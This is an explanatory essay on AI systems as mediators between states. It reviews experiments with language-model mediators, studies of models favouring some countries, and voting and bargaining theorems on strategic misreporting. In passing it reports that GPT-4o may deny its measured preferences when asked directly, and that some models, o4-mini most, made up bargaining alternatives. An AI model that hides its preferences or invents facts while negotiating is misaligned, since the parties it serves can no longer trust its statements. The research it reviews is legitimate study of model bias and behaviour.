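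Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) had earlier used the lowest-agreement score in the United States to draft guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts (*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*). Each run took two weeks, cost about $10,000 and involved more than 1,500 people. The guidelines got 75 to 81 percent support overall and at least 70 to 75 percent in every group the researchers examined, by age, gender, religion, race, education and party. With so many groups, a wrong estimate for one can give a good statement a low score. The organisers of the Israeli-Palestinian dialogues therefore also used a method from X's Community Notes that identifies statements with support on both sides of the main disagreement.

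In the river example, the score protects whole countries well but small groups within them badly, because it counts how many people object and not how much they lose. Suppose people agree to a plan if it makes them better off than no deal. Plan P has 100 percent agreement in A, 75 percent in B and 50 percent in C, so it scores 50. Plan Q scores 90, because only A's river people, a tenth of the country, lose. Plan R harms nobody, but half of C's people gain nothing from it. If they agree anyway, R scores 100 and wins. If they refuse, R scores 50 and Q wins, even though each of A's river people loses 5 points under Q.

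According to Konya and colleagues, the UN has run more than 60 dialogues on the same platform since 2020, in countries including Yemen, Iraq and Haiti. In Libya, a UN envoy used these dialogues to support ceasefire negotiations.

### Improving a deal that already exists

An AI can avoid most of the weighing of the parties' interests by waiting until they have made a deal. The negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed this approach for mediators in 1985 and called it a "post-settlement settlement". After the parties sign, a third party talks to each in confidence and suggests a replacement deal, which takes effect only if both prefer it.

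Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested AI mediation at Stanford with 344 American adults, of whom 319 reached a deal and rated it afterwards. In each pair, one person played a teacher who had bought a web domain by mistake, and the other played a business owner who wanted it. They negotiated a price by text chat. In half of the experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side separately for three minutes and drafted a new agreement. The experiment took place in January 2026, and the paper appeared in December.

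Both sides accepted the new agreement in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87 percent. One side refused in nine pairs, and both refused in one. The AI kept the original price in 73 of the 75 proposals and added other terms, such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer. Only 16 percent of these pairs had included any terms besides the price in their own deals. Participants with the AI rated their satisfaction at 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 for those without.

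Earlier software did much worse. In a 2016 study that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of the 163 pairs whose deals could be improved ended up improving them. That system relied on preferences people had stated before negotiating, and they had to reopen talks to get a better deal. GPT-4.1 asked people for their preferences after they had settled the price, when they had less reason to hide what they wanted, and wrote the new deal for them.

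The high acceptance rate suggests that both sides usually expected to gain, but the experiment didn't measure how much they gained. Participants without AI weren't interviewed, so some of the extra satisfaction may come from the attention of being interviewed. The instructions also told participants that they weren't competing for the bonus and that both sides could earn it. Governments that compare themselves with a rival might turn down an improvement that helps the rival more.

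The design requires little weighing of the parties' interests because they have already settled the price, which is the hardest question. If A, B and C had signed plan Q, the AI couldn't replace it with P or R, since at least one state would refuse. It could still add water releases at harvest time or shared flood warnings. Any advantage a state had gained from its bargaining strength would stay in the treaty.

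When several improvements are possible, the mediator still has to weigh the states' interests against each other. Suppose one change to Q would give each person in A 3 more points and everyone else nothing, while another would give everyone in the basin 1 more point. All three states might accept either. In the experiment, the AI made a single proposal that people could only accept or refuse, so its choice of proposal decided who got the extra gains.

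### Angry buyers and sellers

Most disputes are less friendly than deals over a domain name. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 Americans play an online seller accused of sending the wrong basketball jersey. GPT-4o played every buyer, who wanted a refund. The buyer and seller had each posted a bad review of the other. Some sellers had no mediator, some had another volunteer as mediator, and some had OpenAI's GPT-5, with a smaller version of the model deciding when to step in.

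| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 55 | 47 |
| None | 59 | 54 |
| Human volunteer | 50 | 58 |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The AI did better at calming people down. The sellers' negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 after it spoke, and didn't fall significantly after human mediators spoke. But another language model measured the emotions, and its ratings of anger matched people's ratings only moderately well.

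The AI suggested a trade-off at 38 percent of its opportunities, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators. For example, it suggested that the seller remove a review and give store credit in return for an apology. When the two sides cared about different things, disputes mediated by the AI tended to produce a higher total gain than those mediated by a human, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

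The total depends on a scale the researchers chose. Each side divided 100 points among the issues by how much it cared about each, and Hale and Gratch added the two sides' results. The buyer put 57 points on getting a refund, and the average seller put 39 on refusing one, so a refund raised the total. This is the best-to-worst scale of relative utilitarianism, which gives the two sides equal weight even if the refund would buy a week's food for one side and is a trivial sum to the other. Both the AI and the human mediators could see these points, and the researchers paid the human mediators more for deals that achieved more of the possible joint gain.

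The points were also unstable. When sellers divided their 100 points again after the dispute, the new division correlated only moderately with the old one (0.58). People may learn what they care about by arguing, which is another reason for a mediator to ask them again before it drafts anything.

### Advisers, coaches and delegates

AI can also help each side separately, without a mediator. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online political conversation an assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. The other person then rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let their opponents speak. Neither changed their view of the policy, so the assistant improved the conversation without having to decide whose interests mattered more.

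In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with each player valuing the chips differently. All three players could use Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one game it was an adviser that recommended moves, in another a coach that commented on the player's own plan, and in a third a delegate that acted alone. When asked which they would want again, 44 percent of players chose the adviser and 19 percent chose the delegate.

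The groups did best with the delegate. Human players in an earlier study had achieved about 54 percent of the highest possible total gain, and access to the delegate added about 8 percentage points, but this improvement is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the three comparisons. The adviser and the coach made almost no difference. The model took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn, which left players less time to consider its advice and may have put the adviser and the coach at a disadvantage.

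Zhu and colleagues think that people cancelled out much of the benefit by ignoring or changing the AI's suggestions. Players without AI tended to propose cautious, even trades, such as one chip for one chip. Such trades lower the total, but the players may also have cared about a fair split, which the total doesn't measure because it counts each point equally, whoever receives it. The same could happen on the river if each delegation had an adviser that looked for the highest total. The advisers would favour P, and the delegates of B and C would have good reasons to overrule them.

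### From volunteers to governments

A participant in the domain-name experiment could earn a bonus of up to $3. A bad river treaty could deprive C's fishers of their living for decades, and people with that much to lose may be less willing to accept a draft after a three-minute interview. Researchers could simulate higher stakes cheaply by having language models play the parties too. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, ran more than 14,000 such mediations, based on 330 civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court. Such simulations can help find flaws in a procedure, but a model playing a fisher has no livelihood at stake, so its acceptance of a draft is weak evidence that a real fisher would agree.

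In nearly all of these experiments, the people who accepted a deal were also the people it affected, whereas governments accept deals that affect their whole population. An 87 percent acceptance rate among ministers would therefore be much weaker evidence that a deal benefited everyone than the same rate among buyers and sellers.

Governments also have to answer to people at home. The peacebuilders could answer anonymously, and the seller of a jersey could apologise without anyone else finding out. A minister who makes the same kind of concession may have to defend it before a parliament, a coalition partner or an army, and a treaty the delegations like can still fail at ratification. Private interviews with an AI might help ministers explore a compromise, but the ministers would still have to win support for it at home.

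The models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026. The Habermas Machine used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, and newer systems have overtaken GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Current models would probably draft better and find more trades, but they might not predict people's preferences better without special training. The small model in the Habermas Machine, trained on thousands of real rankings, predicted preferences better than a much larger general-purpose model.

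A better test for relations between states, which none of the experiments described here ran, would give the negotiators constituencies of different sizes. One player could represent ten people and another a hundred, with every constituent's payment depending on the deal and each group voting on whether to ratify it. Researchers could have the AI weight the players equally, by number of constituents, or by what those constituents stood to lose, and see which proposals both groups ratified.

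## Do language models already favour some countries?

An AI mediator without instructions on how to weigh countries will still rank one plan first, and its choice may reflect weights it picked up in training. In the river dispute, it might recommend plan Q because it counts states equally, or because its training made it favour the real countries that B and C represent. The delegations would see the same recommendation either way. Researchers can't observe these weights directly, so they infer them from the model's choices.

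### Ten American lives for one Japanese

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which "implied state of the world" they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked in both orders, since the position of an option can affect the answer. They then looked for the utilities that best reproduced all the answers, giving each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The model should choose x over y with probability

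Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84 percent of the time. The larger the model, the better such utilities predicted its answers.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes involving different numbers of people from different countries, and fitted a curve for each country:

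utility of N lives = a × ln N + b

The exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as one life in another. Since ln 1 is 0, one Japanese life is worth Japan's b. If the two countries have the same a, the matching number of American lives is

N = exp((b for Japan − b for the US) / a)

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. They note that it may deny such preferences if asked directly.

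The ratio of ten is weaker evidence of favouritism than it seems, because the formula exaggerates small differences. The number a measures how strongly the model's preferences depend on the number of lives. If a were half as large and the gap between the two countries stayed the same, the exchange rate would be 100 instead of 10. A model whose preferences depended only weakly on the number of lives could therefore produce a very large ratio from a mild preference between countries.

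The question is also ambiguous, because a model could read the two options as news about the world rather than as a choice between two groups of people. When a critic reworded the question to present a clearer choice, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. The original result is still a warning that a model can treat countries unequally without anyone intending it, but "ten to one" is not a reliable estimate of how a current model would divide a river.

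### The same choice in a news article or a vlog

If a model gave each country a fixed weight, those weights should stay the same whatever it was writing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models faced the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no writing task. They could reason briefly before answering.

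One experiment had five models compare 15 countries on six questions, such as which has cooler people or is more democratic. The researchers varied the setting of each question, for example by placing it within a video script or giving the model no task. Across all pairs of settings for each model and question, the models' choices differed significantly in 37 percent of comparisons. For one model, Llama 3.3 70B, the figure was also 37 percent, while paraphrasing the question had a significant effect in only 10 percent of comparisons. All five models leaned more towards poorer countries in the video script than they did on average, and more towards rich ones when they had no task. An audit that asks questions without a task will therefore find models leaning more towards rich countries than they do on average.

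A second experiment repeated the method of Mazeika and colleagues with 50 outcomes, including a death averted in each of seven world regions. The overall rankings hardly changed between settings (average correlation 0.96), and saving lives generally stayed above receiving money. But 60.8 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. The rate between money and human lives varied by a factor of 1.89.

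This doesn't refute the finding about GPT-4o, which wasn't among the five models. The factor of 2.47 also covers outcomes ranging from bees to nuclear war, so we can't infer from it how much the exchange rate between American and Japanese lives would change. But the study does show that an exchange rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another. None of the settings studied was a negotiation, and an AI mediator would work in several different settings, such as a private talk with one delegation, a draft treaty and a press summary. The results from Trhlik and colleagues give some reason to fear that it would weigh the parties differently in each.

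### What an hour is worth

Some newer models undervalue poorer countries when the question involves money. He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, asked five models whether a user should accept a payment for a one-hour delay to an appointment. They varied the payment from $1 to $25 and the user's country across all 193 UN members to find the amount at which each model switched from no to yes.

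The models' answers averaged $12.20 for people in Europe and $7.50 for people in Africa. For GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the figures were $6.30 and $1.10. Differences in average income explained more than 80 percent of the variation between countries for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the amounts were often unstable. Under one wording of the question, Mistral Large 3 answered $25 for everybody in the world.

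A lower figure for a poorer country can accurately predict what people would accept, and He and colleagues don't claim that any pattern is the fair one. The prediction becomes a problem when a mediator uses it to measure harm. If the new dam delayed ferries by an hour in a European country and an African one, a mediator that took its figures from GLM-5.2 would count a European passenger's hour almost six times as much as an African passenger's. It would be using something close to the Negishi weights of the climate models, even though nobody had chosen them.

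GPT-4o valued American lives less than Pakistani ones, while these models valued African time less than European time. These results come from different models, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that there is no single answer to which countries AI favours. A treaty usually affects lives, time and money, and a model may favour different countries on each.

### Four models at the General Assembly

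International-relations scholars have long used UN votes to estimate where governments stand. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, applied their methods to AI. He gave four models the texts of 5,555 resolutions that the General Assembly adopted without unanimity between 1946 and 2025. He told each model to judge the content alone, not as a representative of any country, and to answer with one word: support, abstain or oppose.

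| Model | Resolutions supported (%) | Closest permanent member since 2001, by agreement | Closest, by estimated position | Supported when the US voted no and China and Russia yes (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 97.3 | China | Russia | 96.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.5 | China | Russia | 83.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8 | China | Russia | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek | 37.8 | France | France | 36.1 |

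The estimated positions of all four models have been farthest from that of the United States this century, although American companies made three of the models. The fourth, DeepSeek, is Chinese and is closest to France.

The two measures name different neighbours because they treat easy agreement differently. The agreement score counts a vote against as −1, an abstention as 0 and a vote in favour as 1, and compares a model with a country over all N resolutions on which both took a position:

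score = 1 − (sum of squared differences) / (4N)

Identical votes score 1, opposite votes score 0, and an abstention paired with a yes or a no scores 0.75. China votes for about 85 percent of these resolutions, so any model that nearly always votes yes will agree with China most of the time, whatever the resolutions are about.

The other measure places every country and model on a single line. It assumes that a voter's inclination to support a resolution is

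β × the voter's position + chance

and estimates the positions and the βs together from all the votes. When a resolution splits the usual blocs, its β is large, and a vote on it reveals a lot about the voter's position. When support has little to do with the blocs, β is near zero and the vote reveals little. On the resolutions that do separate countries, GPT-5, Gemini and Claude voted more like Russia than like China.

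The models' closeness to Russia is less alarming than it sounds. Chupilkin scales the line so that the average position, over all countries and years, is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The three models average −0.17, −0.03 and 0.24 for this century, so they are close to the typical UN member, and Russia happens to be the permanent member nearest to them. The United States is about 2.4 standard deviations from GPT-5. A model can also be near Russia on this line and still disagree strongly with it about Ukraine.

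The resolutions' texts suggest why the models vote this way. A 2020 resolution on the right to food passed by 187 votes to 2, with the United States against, and all four models supported it. It opens by declaring that hunger violates human dignity, but it also covers trade and technology transfer. Similarly, a 2024 resolution on peace in outer space also welcomes a draft treaty by China and Russia. The models seem to respond mainly to a resolution's stated aim, while governments vote on the whole text and its consequences. Because the models could answer with only one word, they couldn't accept the aim and object to a clause, which is much of what a mediator does.

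The Assembly had adopted every resolution in the sample, so the study can't show how the models would judge proposals that most states rejected. Chupilkin also used a single English prompt and took one answer per resolution. Instructions may matter a great deal. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), four models had to act as delegates and vote on 5,602 roll calls from 1946 to 2012. All except Gemini tended to disagree with China and North Korea. That study also used different models and a measure that discounts chance agreement, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result.

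### Who would have cast the veto?

A mediator also has to predict what governments will do, and its predictions can be biased too. Researchers at Yonsei University in Seoul studied this in "As Eastern Powers, I will veto", using UN Security Council records. In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) extended the work to 722 records and added a standard for what an unbiased answer would be. They tested four fairly small models, including GPT-4o-mini.

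In one test, the models voted on 66 rejected draft resolutions as the representative of each permanent member. A model got 1 point for voting yes when the country had voted no, −1 for the reverse, and plus or minus half a point for errors involving an abstention. All four models made France, the United Kingdom and the United States look more supportive than they had been, by 13 to 25 points in total. GPT-4o-mini made China and Russia look much more obstructive, scoring −30 for each, but the other models made China look slightly more supportive than it had been and were close to accurate on Russia.

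In another test, the researchers took resolutions that the Council had adopted, told the models that a veto had blocked each one, and asked which country had probably cast it. Three of the four models named Russia most often, one of them in about 584 of some 650 cases. The fourth, GPT-4o-mini, named the United States most often.

Choi and colleagues treat this concentration on one country as a bias, because nobody had vetoed those resolutions. But Russia and the Soviet Union have used the veto more than any other member, so Russia is a sensible guess for anyone who knows only that a veto occurred. The vote simulation is better evidence, because it compares the models' answers with how each country actually voted.

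The researchers distinguish two meanings of bias. A model can misrepresent how a country behaves, or it can describe the country accurately but fall short of an ideal of equal treatment. They chose the first meaning for relations between states, but a mediator has to avoid both. If a government often blocks agreements, the mediator should consider that when judging which treaties are feasible, but it shouldn't therefore give less weight to the interests of that country's farmers.

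*Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests only what models know about how states behave. Models choose co-sponsors for Security Council drafts, vote as a given country, predict whether a draft will pass and write the speech a delegate would give. The voting task compares their answers with 17,430 real votes. A high score would show that a model understands states, but not which ones it favours when it isn't playing a part.

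### Swapping the names

The cleanest test of whether a country's name matters is to change only the name. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two countries' accounts of historical events. In one French-language version, the models had to answer as a Chinese patriot. GPT-4o-mini chose China's account over Britain's every time, even with an added instruction meant to reduce bias. When the researchers swapped the countries' names, its answers split 53 to 47, which suggests it had relied heavily on the names. Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, gave nearly the same answers after the swap as before, so its choices depended mostly on the content of the accounts.

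*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) used swaps on a larger scale and with much newer models, 12 from American developers and 12 from Chinese ones. The requests were for help with gaining power, reducing someone else's power or taking it from them. Each request had two versions, with the nationalities of the user and the other party exchanged. The study also swapped pairs of neutral countries, to see how much the answers changed when no great power was involved, and included requests that models often refuse but that don't shift power.

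When one side could gain power only at another's expense, the models protected the United States less than other countries. The odds of their refusing to help take power from an American target were 16 percent lower than the odds of their refusing the same request with the roles reversed. When a user could gain power without anyone losing it, the models favoured Americans. They showed no overall bias for or against China, and the developer's country made no detectable difference. Swapping neutral countries had no effect beyond chance.

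These effects are small, with refusal rates differing by at most 1.7 percentage points between countries on the American and Chinese sides. Martorell and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, which a mediator would probably use. A refusal is also a much cruder response than a draft treaty. Still, this is better evidence about current models than the ratio for GPT-4o, and it suggests that their bias between countries is modest, at least on requests like these.

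Hiding the countries' names altogether may not stop models from favouring some of them, because models can often infer who is involved. *TRADEVERSE* (Banerjee and Dasgupta, 2026) replaced the names of all countries, their nationalities and their agencies in the minutes of 1,170 World Trade Organization disputes. Six models still identified the country answering the complaint in 81 to 93 percent of cases, using the products, laws and arguments described. Since the minutes are public, the models may also have seen some of them in training, so a new and confidential dispute might be harder to recognise. But a model could still recognise a river dispute from its details, since few rivers have a large upstream state, a planned dam and exactly three countries on their banks.

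All six models recognised Western countries more often than other countries, by 7 to 17 percentage points when all names were hidden. Better knowledge of a country can have an effect similar to favouritism, because a mediator that knows more about one side's economy and laws can find more terms that suit that side.

### What would neutral mean?

Whether GPT-5 was neutral at the General Assembly depends on whether neutrality means agreeing with most states, with most people or with nobody in particular.

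Every resolution in Chupilkin's sample had more states for it than against it, and GPT-5 supported 97 percent of the resolutions. If neutrality means siding with the larger group of states, GPT-5 was the most neutral of the four models and DeepSeek the least. But this standard gives Tuvalu the same weight as India, and an American diplomat could fairly object that a mediator that endorses whatever the Assembly adopts has taken sides against the United States.

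Agreeing with most people would often lead to the same votes, because the governments of China and India support more than four fifths of the resolutions. But the world's population hasn't been polled on the 5,555 resolutions, and Barberà and Jackson's theorem implies that a government's vote may be a poor guide to what its people would gain.

A model that always abstained would side with no country, yet its agreement score would be at least 0.75 with every country. DeepSeek's score with its closest match, South Sudan, is only 0.737. But a model that always abstained would be useless as a mediator, because a mediator has to propose something. Staying halfway between the parties doesn't solve the problem either, because the midpoint moves towards whichever side demands more.

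A mediator can meet the more modest standard that swapping the parties' names changes only the names in its proposal. This requires no view on who is right about outer space. It also leaves open whether the mediator should count states, people or stakes, since a mediator could pass by following any of those rules consistently.

### A test for a mediator

A useful test would measure the mediator's welfare weights in the task it will actually do. Take two countries with equal populations and incomes, and two treaties. Treaty X gives each person in the first country 3 points more than treaty Y does. Treaty Y gives each person in the second country *g* points more than X does. The testers raise *g* until the mediator switches its recommendation from X to Y. If it adds up gains and switches at 3, it counts people in both countries equally. If it switches at 6, it gives people in the first country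 twice the welfare weight of people in the second.

Then the testers swap the names and repeat the test. If the mediator now switches at 1.5, the name explains the difference. If it switches at 6 again, something else is the cause, perhaps the order the countries appear in. A mediator that follows another rule, such as Nash's, may switch at a value other than 3, but swapping the names shouldn't change that value.

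The same set-up can show which rule the mediator follows. If the first country's population grows tenfold, population weighting moves the switching point from 3 to 30, while state equality leaves it at 3. Making one country poorer without changing anyone's gains in points would show whether the mediator is counting money instead.

Invented disputes suit a test that swaps country names better than real ones do. If a tester swaps Egypt and Ethiopia in a dispute about the Nile, the text gets the geography wrong, and the model may detect the error. Its answer may also change for good reasons, because it has learned facts about each country that the text doesn't mention, such as what the country could do without a deal. Testers should therefore state every relevant fact in the text, so that the name adds no information.

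They should also run the test in each setting where the mediator will work, and in each delegation's language. Martorell and colleagues found that individual models refused requests noticeably more often in some languages than in others. These differences largely cancelled out across models, but that does little to help delegations that share a single mediator.

A model's answers vary from run to run, so the delegations would have to agree beforehand on how large a difference is acceptable. Swapping countries with no connection to the dispute would show how much the answers vary by chance. If swapping A and C moves the recommendation much further than that, C has a reason to ask for another mediator.

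## Could governments mislead the mediator?

A mediator usually learns what a plan is worth to a country from that country's government, which has reasons to misreport it. In the river example, plan P wins the population-weighted sum with 690 million points, against 540 million for Q and 550 million for R. Suppose B's government, which prefers Q, reports three times its real gains from every plan. The totals become 850 million for P, 940 million for Q and 790 million for R. Q wins, and each person in B gets 5 points instead of 2. Any multiplier above 2.25 would have made Q win.

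The mediator can stop this by dividing each state's figures by that state's gain from its own best plan, then weighting by population. Tripling all of B's figures then changes nothing, and P wins again with 118.5 points to 100 for Q and about 98 for R. But this method, like relative utilitarianism, assumes that people in every country have the same amount at stake on average.

Scaling also lets B gain more from a different lie. Suppose B falsely claims that its people would get 2.5 points each without a deal. The mediator would drop P, since B would seem better off refusing it. Under the plain population-weighted sum, R would then beat Q by 10 million points, and people in B would get 3 points each instead of 2. With scaling, B's gain from R appears to be only a fifth of its gain from Q, so Q wins and people in B get 5 points each.

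The same lie can work under Nash's rule. A can get P by falsely claiming that it could build a dam alone, as long as the others believe it. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some language models also made up alternatives when bargaining, OpenAI's o4-mini most of all.

### What the theorems rule out

States still have a reason to misrepresent their preferences when they vote instead of reporting numbers. Suppose their rankings form a cycle: from best to worst, A ranks the options P, R, Q; B ranks them Q, P, R; and C ranks them R, Q, P. They vote on P against Q, and the winner faces R. If everyone votes honestly, Q beats P and then loses to R, which B likes least. If B instead votes for P in the first round, P wins both rounds and B gets its second choice.

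The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that under nearly every voting rule, some party can sometimes do better by misreporting its ranking of the options. The theorem covers rules that pick one winner without using chance, when at least three options can win and the parties may rank them in any order. The only exceptions among these rules are those under which one party always gets its way. Researchers call such misreporting "manipulation", and *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses the word purely as a technical term.

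Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that no procedure, unless it is trivial, can give every party a strategy that is best whatever the others do. This holds even for procedures that don't ask for rankings. It would therefore apply to an AI that interviewed the delegations and then proposed a plan, so replacing ballots with conversation doesn't solve this problem.

Choosing at random would help a little. If the mediator drew one state at random and proposed its favourite plan, no state would have a reason to lie. The mediator could even weight the draw by population, giving A two chances in three. But the chosen plan might be terrible for every other state.

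The theorem shows only that lying sometimes benefits a government. If B and C both put Q first and the majority decides, no government can gain by voting dishonestly. To gain by lying, a government also needs a good idea of what the others will report, because a lie based on a wrong guess can backfire.

Bargaining over money has its own impossibility result. Suppose A might sell C some water. Its value to each government is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100 million dollars, and each knows only its own figure. They agree to name prices in secret and, if C's is higher, to trade at the average. A then gains by asking for more than the water is worth to it, and C by offering less, unless a trade is unlikely anyway. If the water is worth 40 million to A and 60 million to C, A asks for 51.7 million and C offers 48.3 million, so they don't trade and miss a combined gain of 20 million.

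Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can fully solve this problem. Their theorem assumes one buyer and one seller who care only about expected gains, whose private values are independent, and whose ranges of possible values overlap without gaps. If both must expect to do at least as well as without a deal, and no outsider adds money, no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

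In the water example, the two states can do no better than naming prices in secret. The sale goes through only when the water is worth at least $25 million more to C than to A, so the states lose about 16 percent of the possible gains. An outsider could make every worthwhile sale happen by paying a subsidy, but it would have to be at least $16.7 million each time the two states bargained, which is as much as the chance to trade is worth on average.

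### Four ways to make honesty pay

Each theorem holds only under certain conditions, which a mediator can try to change. For example, it could charge each state for the net loss its report causes the others. Suppose a point is worth the same amount of money in every state. If B's exaggeration moves the choice from P to Q, A loses 300 million points and C gains 30 million, so B owes the value of 270 million points. B gains only 120 million points from the switch, so it is better off telling the truth.

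But A would also have to pay when everyone is honest. Without A, the mediator would choose Q, which gives B and C 150 million points more than P does, so A owes 150 million. The money can't simply go to B and C, because they would then exaggerate to collect more. Economists have found payments that stay among the parties, but a sovereign state would refuse them if it expected to do worse than with no deal, which Myerson and Satterthwaite point out can happen.

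False claims are easier to discourage when the question is narrower. Suppose the only issue is how much water A releases in June, and each state prefers amounts closer to its ideal, which is 10 units for A, 30 for B and 40 for C. If the mediator takes the average, about 27, A can pull it down to 23 by claiming to want none. If the mediator takes the middle ideal, 30, A can change the result only by claiming to want more than 30, which would move it further from A's ideal. But if the mediator weights the states by population, A has two thirds of the total weight, so the middle amount is always the one A claims to want.

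In a sale, the mediator can name a single price and let each side accept or reject it. Neither side has a reason to lie, but some deals that would benefit both will fail. A price of 50 million dollars would capture three quarters of the possible gains from the water. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that at most half of the possible gains are lost if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

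Repeated dealings discourage some lies. Suppose a river commission decides how much water to release each June for 20 years. It could let each state declare an emergency in only five of those years, so a government that falsely declares one in an ordinary year has one fewer declaration left for a drought. The economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that limits of this kind can make lying nearly useless when the number of similar decisions is large. But the mediator has to know roughly how often emergencies occur, and a government facing an election may not care whether it has declarations left for later years.

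Checking the facts is the most direct remedy. If B claims that plan Q would irrigate twice as much land as it really would, an independent survey can show that the claim is false. This works for claims about land, water and electricity, but no survey can measure how much a government would mind leaving the talks without a deal.

### What can a go-between find out?

Scholars of war disagree about whether a mediator can get rivals to reveal private information. *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) argues that a mediator that knows only what the sides tell it achieves nothing they couldn't achieve by talking directly.

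Their argument starts from an example, here with one number filled in. Two states dispute a territory, and the first has a 40 percent chance of winning it all in a war. War would cost the first state the equivalent of 10 percent of the territory. It would cost the second either 10 or 50 percent, with equal probability, and only the second knows which. If the first state demands half the territory, the second will accept whatever its costs. If the first demands 90 percent, the second will accept only if its costs are high. The larger demand leads to war half the time, but it brings the first state an average of 60 percent after war costs, instead of 50.

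If the second state admits to a mediator that its costs are high and the mediator passes this on, the second state keeps only 10 percent of the territory. If it claims low costs and the first state believes the mediator, it keeps half. So it lies to the mediator for the same reason it would lie to its rival. If the mediator tells the first state nothing, that state still demands 90 percent.

Fey and Ramsay prove that the result holds for any number of meetings, public or private, and whether the mediator is neutral, biased or interested only in peace. They assume that states can always refuse a settlement, that each state's secret is its own cost of war, and that the mediator has no source of information other than the states and can't offer rewards or make threats.

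The historical record gives them some support. In their reanalysis of 688 disputes, mostly from 1945 to 1984, mediators who mainly carried information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended, while other mediators helped. They also cite work by Savun, who estimated how the chance of success depends on what the mediator already knows:

| Mediator's independent information | Predicted chance of success (%) |
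| --- | --- |
| None | 1.4 |
| Low | 6.0 |
| Medium | 18.2 |
| High | 39.7 |

Savun measured the mediator's information by its embassies, trade and alliances with the two sides. Those ties also give the mediator influence, so the table probably overstates the effect of information alone.

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, reach the opposite conclusion about mediators who start out knowing nothing. In their model, each side is secretly strong or weak. Suppose the chances are even, a war destroys 30 percent of what the sides are fighting over, a strong side takes everything that is left from a weak one, and equals split it. Each side tells the mediator in private whether it is strong. The mediator then follows a fixed rule:

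| Reports | What the mediator does |
| --- | --- |
| Both weak | Proposes an equal split |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70 to 30 for the strong side in 62.5 percent of cases, otherwise an equal split |
| Both strong | Proposes an equal split half the time, otherwise quits, and they fight |

A strong side offered half doesn't know whether its rival is weak. If it knew the rival was weak, it would fight, because it would win 70 percent. Without knowing this, it would get exactly half on average by fighting, so it may as well accept. A weak side has nothing to gain from pretending to be strong, because it might face a strong rival, in which case the mediator could quit and the weak side could lose everything. War breaks out in 12.5 percent of cases, compared with at least 20 percent if the sides honestly revealed their strength to each other instead.

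Both results are correct, and they differ because the sides hide different things in each model. In Fey and Ramsay's model, the secret is what a war would cost the second state. That doesn't change what the first state would get by fighting, so the first state can use the information only to decide how much to demand. In the other model, the secret is strength, which affects what both sides would get in a war. A mediator can therefore prevent a war by keeping a strong side unsure whether it would win. In the river example, how angry C's voters would be if talks failed is more like a cost, while a hidden flaw in A's dam is more like strength because it would affect everyone downstream.

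The mediator that Hörner and colleagues describe must also be willing to quit. If both sides expect it to keep looking for a deal whatever they say, a weak side can safely claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues concede that where a commitment to quit is hard to enforce, mediation may work no better than direct talks.

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) argues that a neutral mediator is often not believed, even when it has its own information. A mediator that only wants peace has a reason to warn each side that the other will fight, whether or not this is true, because the warning makes concessions more likely. Neither side can therefore learn much from the warning. A mediator that favours one side would be happy for that side to concede nothing, so that side has reason to trust the mediator when it advises a concession.

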